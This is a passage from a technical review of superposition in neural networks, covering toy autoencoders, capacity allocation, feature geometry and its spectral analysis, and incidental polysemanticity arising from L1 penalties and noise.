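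"Toy Models of Superposition" reports an experiment on networks with two features and one dimension. The experiment varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that each feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. The results at each setting are averaged over ten trained networks, excluding the one with the highest loss. The resulting phase diagram has three regions: in one the network drops the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and in the third the two features share the dimension. The sharing region covers more of the diagram as the features become rarer.

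A short calculation reproduces this shape. If feature strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the code x = f₁ − f₂ gives an expected squared error of p²/6 on each feature. Dropping a feature gives an error of p/3 − p²/4 on that feature if the decoder returns its mean. With equal importance, sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because it preserves the less important feature but adds error to the more important one.

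Elhage and colleagues describe the boundaries as a first-order phase change, in which the losses of two different codes cross and the best weights jump from one code to the other. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias and found that the best weights move smoothly in part of the diagram. He also found a "confused feature" regime when both features are common and important. Both weights are then close to 1/√2, so the decoder returns the average of the two features for each of them. If both features are always present, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature and returning 0 for it. A bias set to the dropped feature's mean would also lower that 1/3 to 1/12. A unit can therefore respond to two common features even when a decoder cannot separate them.

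With three features and two dimensions, an important third feature can take one dimension for itself while the other two features share the remaining one. A feature can therefore end up sharing a dimension because another feature became more important.

### Controls and larger versions

If scarcity causes the sharing, sharing should disappear when there are as many dimensions as features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this with 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions, at seven levels of sparsity and with three random seeds per level. Every feature received its own dimension, with almost no loss. In the first run, about 82 percent of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps when each was present on 1 percent of inputs. With 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take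 longer to separate, and an undertrained network can look like one with too few dimensions.

Bal also trained networks with two, four and eight times as many features as dimensions. When features were absent at least 80 percent of the time, no feature had its own dimension in any of these networks. The results for dense data are harder to interpret. Bal's index of sharing is a feature's capacity divided by the squared length of its direction, so a feature whose direction has negligible length can score as if it had its own dimension. By this index, all 160 dense features have their own dimensions in a 20-dimensional space, which is impossible.

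Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present in each input. In narrow networks, the features split into a group whose directions had substantial length and a group whose directions had almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width grew, the second group shrank until the network represented every feature. At every width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so the represented features shared dimensions even when other features were dropped.

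The reasoning resembles the two-feature calculation. If K features are present on an average input, omitting a feature adds an average loss proportional to K/N. Representing all N features gives a loss of roughly (K²/(Nd)) log(N/K), up to a constant. This second loss drops below the first when the width d reaches order K log(N/K). That threshold depends much more on how many features occur together than on how many exist, since it nearly doubles when K doubles but grows only logarithmically with N. When some features are more frequent than others, Guo and colleagues find that the frequent ones are more likely to be represented and occupy more space.

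### Codes in a layer of neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments is linear, so the networks show features sharing dimensions but have no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wf), f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They trained this network with ten features and five neurons, each feature having 75 percent of the importance of the one before. Because small networks often settle on poor solutions, they trained 1,000 at each sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. These best networks used different codes as the features became rarer:

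| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Code in the other neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | None | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | Three features in two neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | Five features in three neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | Six features in four neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | Eight features in five neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | A different pair of neurons for each feature | 10 |

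In an idealised version of the three-in-two code, feature A has weights (1, 1) into the two neurons, feature B has (1, −1) and feature C has (−1, 1). When each occurs alone at strength 1, A activates both neurons, B only the first and C only the second, so each neuron responds to two features and is polysemantic. The decoder computes h₁ + h₂ − 1 for A, h₁ − h₂ for B and h₂ − h₁ for C, and sets negative results to zero. It exactly reconstructs any feature that occurs alone at strength 1. If B and C occur together at that strength, their contributions cancel in each neuron's input and both are lost.

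In the six-in-four code, one neuron distinguishes three more important features from three less important ones. Each more important feature activates two of the remaining three neurons, and each less important one activates a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues found no simple description of the five-in-three code. In the last row of the table, the ten features use all ten possible pairs of five neurons, so each neuron responds to four features.

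Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this experiment. The network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU is an obstacle. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it positive and the neurons behave linearly. With enough features, a network without a bias can imitate one. They therefore trained another network to return the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). With 100 features and 40 neurons, all neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present at least 30 percent of the time. At 3 percent, a few highly polysemantic neurons represented the less important features, and at 0.1 percent every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so they would look more monosemantic than they are if judged by their strongest activations.

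Rare features do not always lead to sharing, even when neurons are scarce. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of its sparse input features. Trained on squared error, it computed half the features and dropped the rest. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, the network handled all of them through a shared code. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. Whether neurons are shared depends on the task and the loss as well as the number of features.

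### How a network divides its capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat dropping a feature, having it share dimensions and giving it a dedicated dimension as ways of dividing limited capacity among features. The capacities Cᵢ add up to at most d. If more capacity for any feature always lowers the loss, then all features with fractional capacities must have the same marginal benefit at the optimum, because otherwise moving a little capacity from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature with a full dimension may have a higher marginal benefit, since it cannot take more capacity, and a dropped feature may have a lower one.

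Features end up with fractions of a dimension when returns on capacity diminish, so that the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second half. Spreading capacity across features then gives a lower loss. If the second half reduces the loss more, the loss is lower when some features get whole dimensions and others get nothing.

They work this out for a network whose target is a single number, the sum of vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes d weighted sums of the features, squares them, and adds the squares and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

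L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖aᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (aᵢ·aⱼ)²

The kurtosis κ is the average of fᵢ⁴. It is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. A higher kurtosis gives more weight to representing each feature correctly, relative to the interference in the second sum. Once the lengths of the directions are optimal, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

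2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ) ]²

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the d most important features take all the capacity. If κ is exactly 3, the benefit does not depend on capacity, and again no feature gains from a fractional share unless some features are equally important.

Above the threshold, the bracket has the same value, θ, for all features that share dimensions. Features with vᵢ above θ get a full dimension, those with vᵢ below 2θ/(κ − 1) get none, and those in between share. If a feature is present with probability p and its values when present are uniformly distributed around zero, κ is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and the features that share can differ in importance by a factor of up to 17.5.

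For example, three such features could have importances 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with two dimensions to represent them. At p = 0.05, the most important feature gets a whole dimension, and the other two get about 0.69 and 0.31 of the second. If the features are always present, κ is 1.8, and the first two get a dimension each while the third gets none.

The threshold of 3 is specific to this network, which computes one number and does not reconstruct its input. Scherlis and colleagues compared this network with the tied autoencoder for quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations. Both have regions where a feature is dropped, shares a dimension or has its own, but the boundaries depend on the activation function. Capacity changes smoothly in the single-output network, but stays close to one half over a wide range in the tied autoencoder, because features pair off in opposite directions. With six features in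 three dimensions, the autoencoder can keep a feature in a shared dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others, which the theory for the single-output network would not predict.

### How large the gain from sharing can be

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much superposition can lower the reconstruction error. The autoencoder has tied weights and no bias, all features are equally important, and feature values are distributed symmetrically around zero. Instead of applying a ReLU, the decoder raises each reading to an odd power r, such as 3. The gain of a set of weights is how much lower its error is than that of a network that always returns zero.

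Without superposition, the best gain is of order pd, since only d features can have their own dimensions and each is present with probability p. A linear decoder cannot do better even if the feature directions overlap. With superposition, if r is at least 3 and there are more than dʳ features, the best gain is between order min(pdʳ, dp^{1/r}) and order pdʳ. If the feature values also follow a suitably regular distribution, such as the normal, the gain cannot exceed order d.

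When p is at most 1/dʳ, the upper and lower bounds agree, and superposition multiplies the best gain by a factor of order dʳ⁻¹. With ten dimensions and a cubic decoder, this factor is about 100 for features present on at most one input in a thousand. For more common features the bounds differ, but at p = 0.05 and r = 3 the lower bound is still about seven times pd. Both figures leave out constants that the theorem does not specify.

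Like a ReLU with a negative bias, the power function shrinks small readings much more than large ones. The proof uses dʳ directions whose overlaps are all of order 1/√d. After the decoder raises the interference that one active feature causes in another to the power r, its square is of order 1/dʳ. The sum of these squares over dʳ features stays bounded, so the interference does not overwhelm the signal.

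These theorems show that the best weights use superposition, but not whether training finds those weights. The directions in the proof come from an algebraic construction over finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think gradient descent is unlikely to converge to anything so structured. When they optimised the weights numerically for 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, the gain followed the predicted trend for very rare features, but the result for more common features was ambiguous.

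### From the toy model to an overcomplete layer

In an overcomplete autoencoder, the scarcity argument applies whenever the number of hidden units m is smaller than the number of features N, even if m far exceeds the input dimension d. But the toy model's result does not transfer unchanged, because a sparse autoencoder applies its ReLU before a linear decoder. The ReLU therefore cannot remove interference between features from the output, as the toy model's ReLU does.

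If two features have perpendicular directions but only one latent is available to represent them, the latent could lie along either direction or halfway between. In each case, the best reconstruction with a decoder bias has an error of p(1 − p), so sharing the latent is no better than dropping a feature. A linear decoder produced the same tie in the smallest case.

An overcomplete layer can also reconstruct a feature that has no latent of its own, because its decoder columns normally span the whole input space. In the earlier example, with five features at the corners of a pentagon and four latents, features 2 to 5 can each have a latent whose decoder column lies along the feature's direction, leaving feature 1 without one. Feature 1's direction equals 1.618 times the sum of the directions of its neighbours, features 2 and 5. An encoder can make latents 2 and 5 respond at strength 1 to their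 own features, at 1.618 to feature 1, and not at all to the others. Latents 3 and 4 can each use a negative bias to respond only to their own feature. The autoencoder then reconstructs all five features exactly when they occur one at a time at strength 1. Making latents 2 and 5 polysemantic avoids the error of 1 that would occur each time feature 1 appeared if no latent responded to it.

Sharing latents is less advantageous in high dimensions. In a plane, two latents can reconstruct a missing feature, but in 512 dimensions an exact reconstruction generally needs hundreds. A TopK rule prevents the autoencoder from using that many, and an L1 penalty penalizes it heavily. The autoencoder may then use a few latents to reconstruct part of the feature, or leave it out. When there are fewer latents (m) than features (N), some features must lack a latent of their own, but the amount of sharing also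 depends on the sparsity term.

### The assumption of a fixed list of independent features

All these calculations start from a known list of features, and most assume that the features occur independently. Independence is the easier assumption to relax. In the two-feature code, the error is twice the probability that both features are present, whatever their correlation. If the two are equally common and a dropped feature is returned as 0, sharing a unit produces less error than dropping one feature when each is present in fewer than half of the cases where the other is. Features that never occur together can share a unit without error.

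Elhage and colleagues found that correlation also influences which features share dimensions. They trained a network to represent 20 features in ten dimensions. The features were split into two sets of ten, and those within a set always appeared together. The network gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps were between sets. This would help explain why a polysemantic neuron's features often seem unrelated, because features from different contexts rarely interfere.

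When two features always appeared together and space was short, some networks stored only their sum. It is then unclear whether to count them as two features. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions and prefer to call something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a particular problem here because the definition assumes that a feature would have its own neuron if the network were large enough.

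Some features may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curved surfaces and some concepts in several dimensions. The number of features in such a structure depends on how finely one divides it, so whether N exceeds m also depends on that choice.

Defenders of the scarcity view need to show only that useful features outnumber units, not exactly how many features there are. Elhage and colleagues argue that language models have many very rare features, such as those for people with a modest public presence, whose names may appear less than once in a million tokens. They also cite the larger share of polysemantic neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and probably rarer. That pattern fits the theory, but it could have other causes. Cammarata reports that architectural changes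 alone made nearly all last-layer neurons interpretable, which is difficult to explain if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

The large number of possible features makes the theory hard to refute in a trained network. Researchers can attribute any shared unit to features they have not yet identified, even after adding more units. Experiments on artificial data avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the number of features.

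## The arrangements of feature directions that training produces

An experimenter who sets the number of features can also see which direction training gives each one. Many arrangements of these directions use the full capacity of a space, but they differ in how features share units. If the features overlap only in pairs, the axes can be chosen so that each unit responds to two features. If they all overlap in one large group, most units respond to many features regardless of which axes are chosen.

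### The shapes in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained their tied ReLU autoencoder, which had 30 hidden dimensions, on 400 equally important features and varied how rare the features were. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions, since a stored feature has a length near 1 and a dropped one a length near 0. As the features became rarer, the number stored per dimension rose unevenly, with a plateau at one and another at two over a wide range of sparsity. At the second plateau, the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

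The capacities of individual features also clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape. When all directions have equal length, a feature's capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of its squared overlaps with the other features. The last column of the table gives the total squared error on the inactive features when one feature has strength 1, every direction has length 1 and there is no bias.

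| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Capacity | Error from one active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 twice | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 three times | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 1/(1 + 3/2) = 2/5 | 0.19 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.333 twice, 0.138 twice, −0.333 once, −0.805 twice | 1/(1 + 5/3) = 3/8 | 0.26 |

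A square antiprism is a box with its top face turned 45 degrees. The overlaps in the table are for the height at which its directions form a tight frame.

In every row, the capacity equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The groups are small, so only a few fractions occur.

Opposite pairs are common because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so with one active feature and no bias, only positive overlaps cause error. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no positive overlap between any two of them, and the directions must form d mutually perpendicular opposite pairs to reach that maximum. Any code with more than two features per dimension therefore has some positive overlaps, which cause errors unless a negative bias removes them.

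The same geometry explains much of the splitting into perpendicular groups. If N directions span d dimensions and no two overlap positively, they must fall into at least N − d mutually perpendicular groups. Five features in three dimensions therefore need at least two groups, such as a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it, which together form a triangular bipyramid. Elhage and colleagues had expected each feature in this shape to have a capacity of 3/5, the average, but they found 2/3 for features in the triangle and 1/2 for those in the pair. For shapes with positive overlaps, they suggest that perpendicular groups help by limiting how many features can interfere at once.

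Shapes that store more features per dimension reconstruct them less accurately when features occur together. Opposite pairs store two features per dimension, triangles 1.5 and tetrahedra 1.33. When two features in the same shape are active at strength 1, both disappear in a pair, giving a squared error of 2. In a triangle they come back at half strength, with an error of 0.5, and in a tetrahedron at two thirds, with an error of 0.22. Rarer features are active together less often, which favours the denser shapes.

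### Charges on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their electrical energy. Elhage and colleagues derive the connection from the loss on inputs with one active feature. If a fixed number of equally important features have directions of length 1 and all biases are zero, the only part of this loss that can change is

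Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ)²

This is an energy for points on a sphere that repel one another. It also helps explain the antiprism. Eight features at the corners of a cube would have the same capacity of 3/8, but each would cause an error of 0.33, compared with 0.26 for the antiprism. The antiprism is also the solution to the Thomson problem for eight electrons.

Unlike electrons, which repel at any distance, two features at 90 degrees or more do not interact at all in this formula. Four features in three dimensions have zero energy both as a tetrahedron and as an opposite pair with one feature on each of the two remaining axes. Which arrangement the network learns depends on inputs with several active features, which the formula leaves out. The network can also change the number of stored features, the biases and the lengths of the feature directions. In the pentagon, for example, it learns a slightly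 negative bias that removes small positive readings, and longer directions that make up for the lost strength.

Differences between features, such as how often they occur, distort the shapes. Five features in a plane, each present on 5 percent of inputs, form a regular pentagon. If one of them becomes more frequent, the other four move away from it, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer. When it is rare enough, the network stops representing it and the other four form two opposite pairs. This change is sudden because it happens at the point where the losses of the two arrangements cross.

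Gradient descent often failed to find the best arrangement of features in two dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. Arrangements also changed during training. In one run that ended with every feature in an opposite pair, the capacities of individual features jumped from one value to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time.

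### Identifying the shapes from eigenvalues

Looking at overlaps pair by pair becomes impractical with hundreds of features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use a single d × d matrix instead, called the frame operator:

F = AAᵀ = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ

For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the sum of the squared overlaps between u and the feature directions, so it measures how crowded the space is along u. Reordering the features rearranges the table of overlaps AᵀA but leaves F unchanged.

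Their main theorem is that if the capacities add up to d, each stored feature aᵢ lies in a single eigenspace of F, meaning that Faᵢ = λaᵢ for some number λ. As shown earlier, no feature's capacity exceeds its leverage hᵢ and the leverages add up to d, so the capacities can add up to d only if each one equals the corresponding leverage. The capacity is ‖aᵢ‖⁴/(aᵢᵀFaᵢ) and the leverage is aᵢᵀF⁻¹aᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these are equal only if aᵢ is an eigenvector of F.

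Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. Within one eigenspace, F is λ times the identity, so the directions there form a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues proved this division into perpendicular groups in 2022. They also showed that a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue of its group, Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖²/λ.

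Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the theorem with five features named after two games. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on the perpendicular axis:

- rock (1/2, √3/2, 0), paper (1/2, −√3/2, 0), scissors (−1, 0, 0)
- heads (0, 0, 1), tails (0, 0, −1)

The squared first coordinates add up to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 3/2, the second to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the third to 2. The products of different coordinates add up to zero, so F is diagonal, with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The plane of the triangle has eigenvalue 3/2, and the axis of the pair has 2. The capacities are therefore 2/3 for each of the three hand signs and 1/2 for each side of the coin, and they add up to 3.

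Two features at 60 degrees in a plane waste some capacity. The eigenvalues of F are 3/2 and 1/2, and each feature has three quarters of its squared length in the first eigenspace and one quarter in the second. The average of the eigenvalues, weighted by these fractions, is 1.25, and each feature's capacity is 1 divided by that average, or 0.8. Ivanov and colleagues call the division of a feature's squared length among the eigenspaces its spectral measure. It can be calculated for the columns of any weight matrix.

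For directions of length 1, the eigenvalue is 4/3 for a tetrahedron, 5/2 for a pentagon and 8/3 for a square antiprism. The eigenvalue alone does not always identify the shape, because a cube also has 8/3, and several perpendicular opposite pairs all have eigenvalue 2 and so share one eigenspace of F. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also examine the table of overlaps within each eigenspace. They compare the table's eigenspaces with those that each possible pattern of symmetry would produce. For the triangle, the table has eigenvalue 0 for the vector (1, 1, 1) and 3/2 for every vector perpendicular to it. Any set of equal-length directions with this two-part pattern is a simplex, such as an opposite pair, a triangle or a tetrahedron.

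The theorem assumes full capacity and does not prove that training reaches it. To test whether it does, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. Total capacity was always close to the number of dimensions, d, but fell slightly short when features were very rare. A small shortfall limits how many features can depart from the pattern. For example, if 2 percent of the capacity is unused, features whose capacity is at least 20 percent below their leverage can account for at most 10 percent of the total leverage.

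Random directions can also have a high total capacity, so a high total alone does not indicate regular shapes. The capacities of 1,024 random unit vectors add up to about 99 percent of the maximum in 16 dimensions, but only 67 percent in 512. The result is therefore much more informative for the wider networks. Ivanov and colleagues also show that, when all features are equally sparse, gradient descent does not rotate the eigenspaces of a sufficiently symmetric tight frame, so training can stay at such a shape. This does not mean that training will reach one.

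### One large group or many small ones

A network can also use its full capacity with one large group of features instead of small ones. Scherlis and colleagues found that their network with squared activations and a single output puts all features with fractional capacity into one group. This network and the one that forms small groups both train on squared error, so the difference comes from the activation function and the task.

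In the single-output network, positive and negative overlaps increase the loss equally, so opposite pairs have no advantage. The loss depends on the directions only through their lengths and capacities. At the optimum, the squared lengths of the features that share dimensions are proportional to their capacities, as in a single tight frame. Splitting these features into small groups would also require the capacities in each group to sum to a whole number. For example, four features with capacities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 can share two dimensions, but they cannot split into two groups because no smaller set of them sums to 1.

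In the tied autoencoder, the lengths of the feature vectors matter more because the network must reconstruct each feature at the right strength. Separate groups can have different ratios of squared length to capacity, which gives the network more freedom to set the lengths. Scherlis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that this explains the small groups.

When the features form many small groups, rotating the hidden layer can make the units easier to interpret by giving each one just a few features, but no rotation can do this when the features form one large group. Both arrangements can have the same number of features and dimensions, so a shortage of units does not determine how many features each unit mixes.

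### Correlated features

All the shapes so far come from independent features. Elhage and colleagues found that training prefers to give correlated features the perpendicular directions described earlier. When there is too little room for that, features that occur together lie close together, so their overlaps are positive. The least preferred arrangement stores only their sum. Features that never occur together tend to have negative overlaps. In one experiment with six features in three correlated pairs, the directions formed a hexagon with each pair side by side when the features were rare. As the features became more frequent, the directions in each pair gradually merged.

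A positive overlap between correlated features can reduce the error. Suppose two features always have the same value f, and both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension. Each reading is then ½f + ½f = f, the correct value, with half coming from interference by the other feature. If the directions were opposite, the features would cancel and both readings would be zero.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens whenever the data lie in a subspace small enough for the hidden layer to represent. A linear autoencoder then reconstructs every feature exactly, and the interference in feature i equals (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)fᵢ, so it always has the same sign as the feature. The squared lengths of the directions add up to at most d. The alternative, giving each of N features a direction of length near 1 and filtering the interference with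 a ReLU, needs a total near N. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours the linear solution.

The same data can produce different arrangements depending on the width of the hidden layer. The first test used 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, as principal component analysis does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

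Their main experiment trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs long. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Because each feature is the presence of a known word, the full list of features is known, and the correlations between them are realistic. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but grew stronger again when the researchers added weight decay. They judged the clustering from two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances.

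In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the feature directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The direction for "January" is closer to those for "December" and "February" than to the one for "August", because January appears more often with those two months. The direction for "Christmas" lies near the one for "December", so the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage names all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

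The network can rely heavily on context to reconstruct a word, as it does for words about the Beatles. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the reconstruction explained more than half the variance on new passages, but almost none when the word was the only one in the input. Interference from the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias prevented many false readings by filtering out interference.

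These results complicate the explanation of why a polysemantic unit's features often seem unrelated. In the 2022 experiment with two sets of ten features, the overlaps were between features from different sets, which rarely occurred together, but in the text experiment many were between related words. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. A few principal components capture much of the variation in text, whereas in the earlier experiments every component had substantial variance, so dropping any of them lost a lot of information. With strong compression, a unit may respond to both "December" and "Christmas" because the network has stored two features along similar directions, although an observer might mistake them for one feature.

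### Whether large networks have this geometry

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less certain that the geometry would.

Experiments with more features give mixed support for regular shapes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the learned directions sometimes resemble equiangular tight frames. In a model with separate encoder and decoder weights, the overlaps were small and averaged zero, which is also consistent with random directions. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Liu and colleagues (2025) between a toy model and open-weight language models. If feature directions are spread evenly, their average squared overlap is about 1/d, and the toy model predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/d. In the language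 models, loss fell roughly as 1/d^0.91. Random directions have the same average squared overlap, so this result is not evidence for regular shapes such as pentagons or antiprisms.

Researchers have found other structures in language models, including clusters of related features (Bricken et al., cited in Prieto et al.), circular arrangements of the months and of the days of the week (Engels et al., 2025, cited in Prieto et al.), and quantities that vary along curved surfaces (Gurnee et al., 2026, cited in Shi et al.). Shi et al. add that nobody has established how common such structures are.

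Months may be arranged in a circle because the model compresses twelve separate features into a few dimensions. The circle could also represent position in the year, which needs only two features, the sine and cosine of an angle, and these fit in two dimensions without superposition. Prieto and colleagues call the first kind of arrangement presence-coding, because each feature indicates whether something is present, and the second value-coding.

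Value-coding was demonstrated in a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so correlations between inputs could not have produced a map. Yet a linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The network was using this map to solve the task, since keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them reduced it to 22 percent.

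To test for small perpendicular groups in a language model, one would need to estimate the feature directions, calculate each feature's spectral measure, and check whether the capacities cluster at simple fractions more than those of random directions do. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly measured whether features in real models lie in single eigenspaces. The estimates are also a problem, because a sparse autoencoder that splits one feature among several latents changes the number of estimated directions and their overlaps, and an invertible change of coordinates changes the angles between them.

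Retraining would be a more direct test for circles and clusters. One could train small language models of several widths on text altered so that neighbouring months no longer occur together more often than distant ones. If the circle comes from compressing correlated features, it should disappear on the altered text, and it should weaken as the model gets wider, as it did in the word experiment. If the model uses the circle to calculate with dates, the circle should remain after both changes as long as the task still requires those calculations, and removing the plane it lies in should impair them.

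## The view that units are shared by accident of training

Small autoencoders can end up with shared units even when they have more hidden units than features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) and traced the sharing to the random starting weights. Two unrelated features can by chance both start out most strongly connected to the same unit, and training can then strengthen both connections until the unit represents both features. The loss is exactly the same as it would be with one unit per feature. They think this incidental polysemanticity can occur alongside sharing caused by a shortage of units.

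### An autoencoder with room for every feature

In their experiment, exactly one feature is present in each input, always at strength 1. The input therefore has one coordinate per feature (d = N), and the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are features (m ≥ N). The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, and there are no biases:

h = Wᵀx, x̂ = ReLU(Wh) = ReLU(WWᵀx)

Here W has N rows and m columns. Row i, written wᵢ, lists the weights between feature i and the hidden units, so it is also the list of hidden activities when feature i is present. Output j is then ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ). The loss, added up over the N possible inputs, is

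L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

The first term is smallest when each row has length 1, and the second is smallest when no two rows have a positive dot product. The third term is an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, a penalty that the toy model of Elhage and colleagues did not have.

One solution gives each feature its own unit. In another, dogs and airplanes share a unit, with weights of 1 and −1 respectively. This is the earlier code x = f₁ − f₂, which fails only when both features are present, and here they never are. The penalty is the same as with separate units, because each feature has a single weight of size 1. A unit cannot represent a third feature without error, because two of the three weights would have the same sign and overlap positively.

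The dog and airplane features are in superposition by Shi and colleagues' definition, but not by Elhage and colleagues' criterion, because the layer has no more features than dimensions.

### Why the penalty matters

Without the L1 penalty, rotating the hidden layer would change nothing, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The penalty removes this symmetry. If a row of length 1 is spread evenly over four units, each weight is 1/2 and the penalty is 2λ, but if it lies on one unit, the penalty is λ. Codes that line up with the units therefore have a smaller penalty, which makes the number of features a unit represents meaningful.

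A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* asked why the penalty was needed, since every unit would respond to many features without it. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that every unit would then have nonzero weights for every feature, but replied that in a layer with rotational symmetry, polysemanticity should be about the angles between features, not individual units. Without a penalty, the best solutions only require those angles to be at least 90 degrees, and they doubted that such a layer should be called polysemantic.

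In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) report that neural noise (random disturbances to the units' activities) can replace the penalty as a cause of incidental polysemanticity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training with noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which make neurons fire sparsely.

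In a linear hidden layer, noise that adds either σ or −σ to each unit can favour individual units, but independent Gaussian noise of equal variance cannot, because it has the same distribution after any rotation. Suppose overlap with the active feature gives an inactive feature a reading of −σ before noise. If the inactive feature has a single weight of 1, the noise shifts this reading up or down by σ, so the ReLU always outputs 0. If it has four weights of 1/2, the noise raises the reading by 2σ on one input in 16, and the ReLU outputs a false signal of σ.

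### How a feature settles on one unit

Lecomte and colleagues draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so each row starts with a length of about 1. If we ignore interference between features, gradient descent changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ

up to constants that only rescale λ and time. The first term comes from reconstructing the feature and is proportional to the weight. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight, large or small. Weights larger than θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink.

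For example, let λ be 0.12 and let a feature have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on three units. The squared length is 0.7, so the threshold θ is 0.4. The first two weights grow and the third shrinks. By the time the third reaches zero, the others are about 0.75 and 0.50, and the threshold has risen to about 0.62, so the second weight shrinks too. Eventually only the first is left, at about 0.93. The penalty keeps it slightly below 1.

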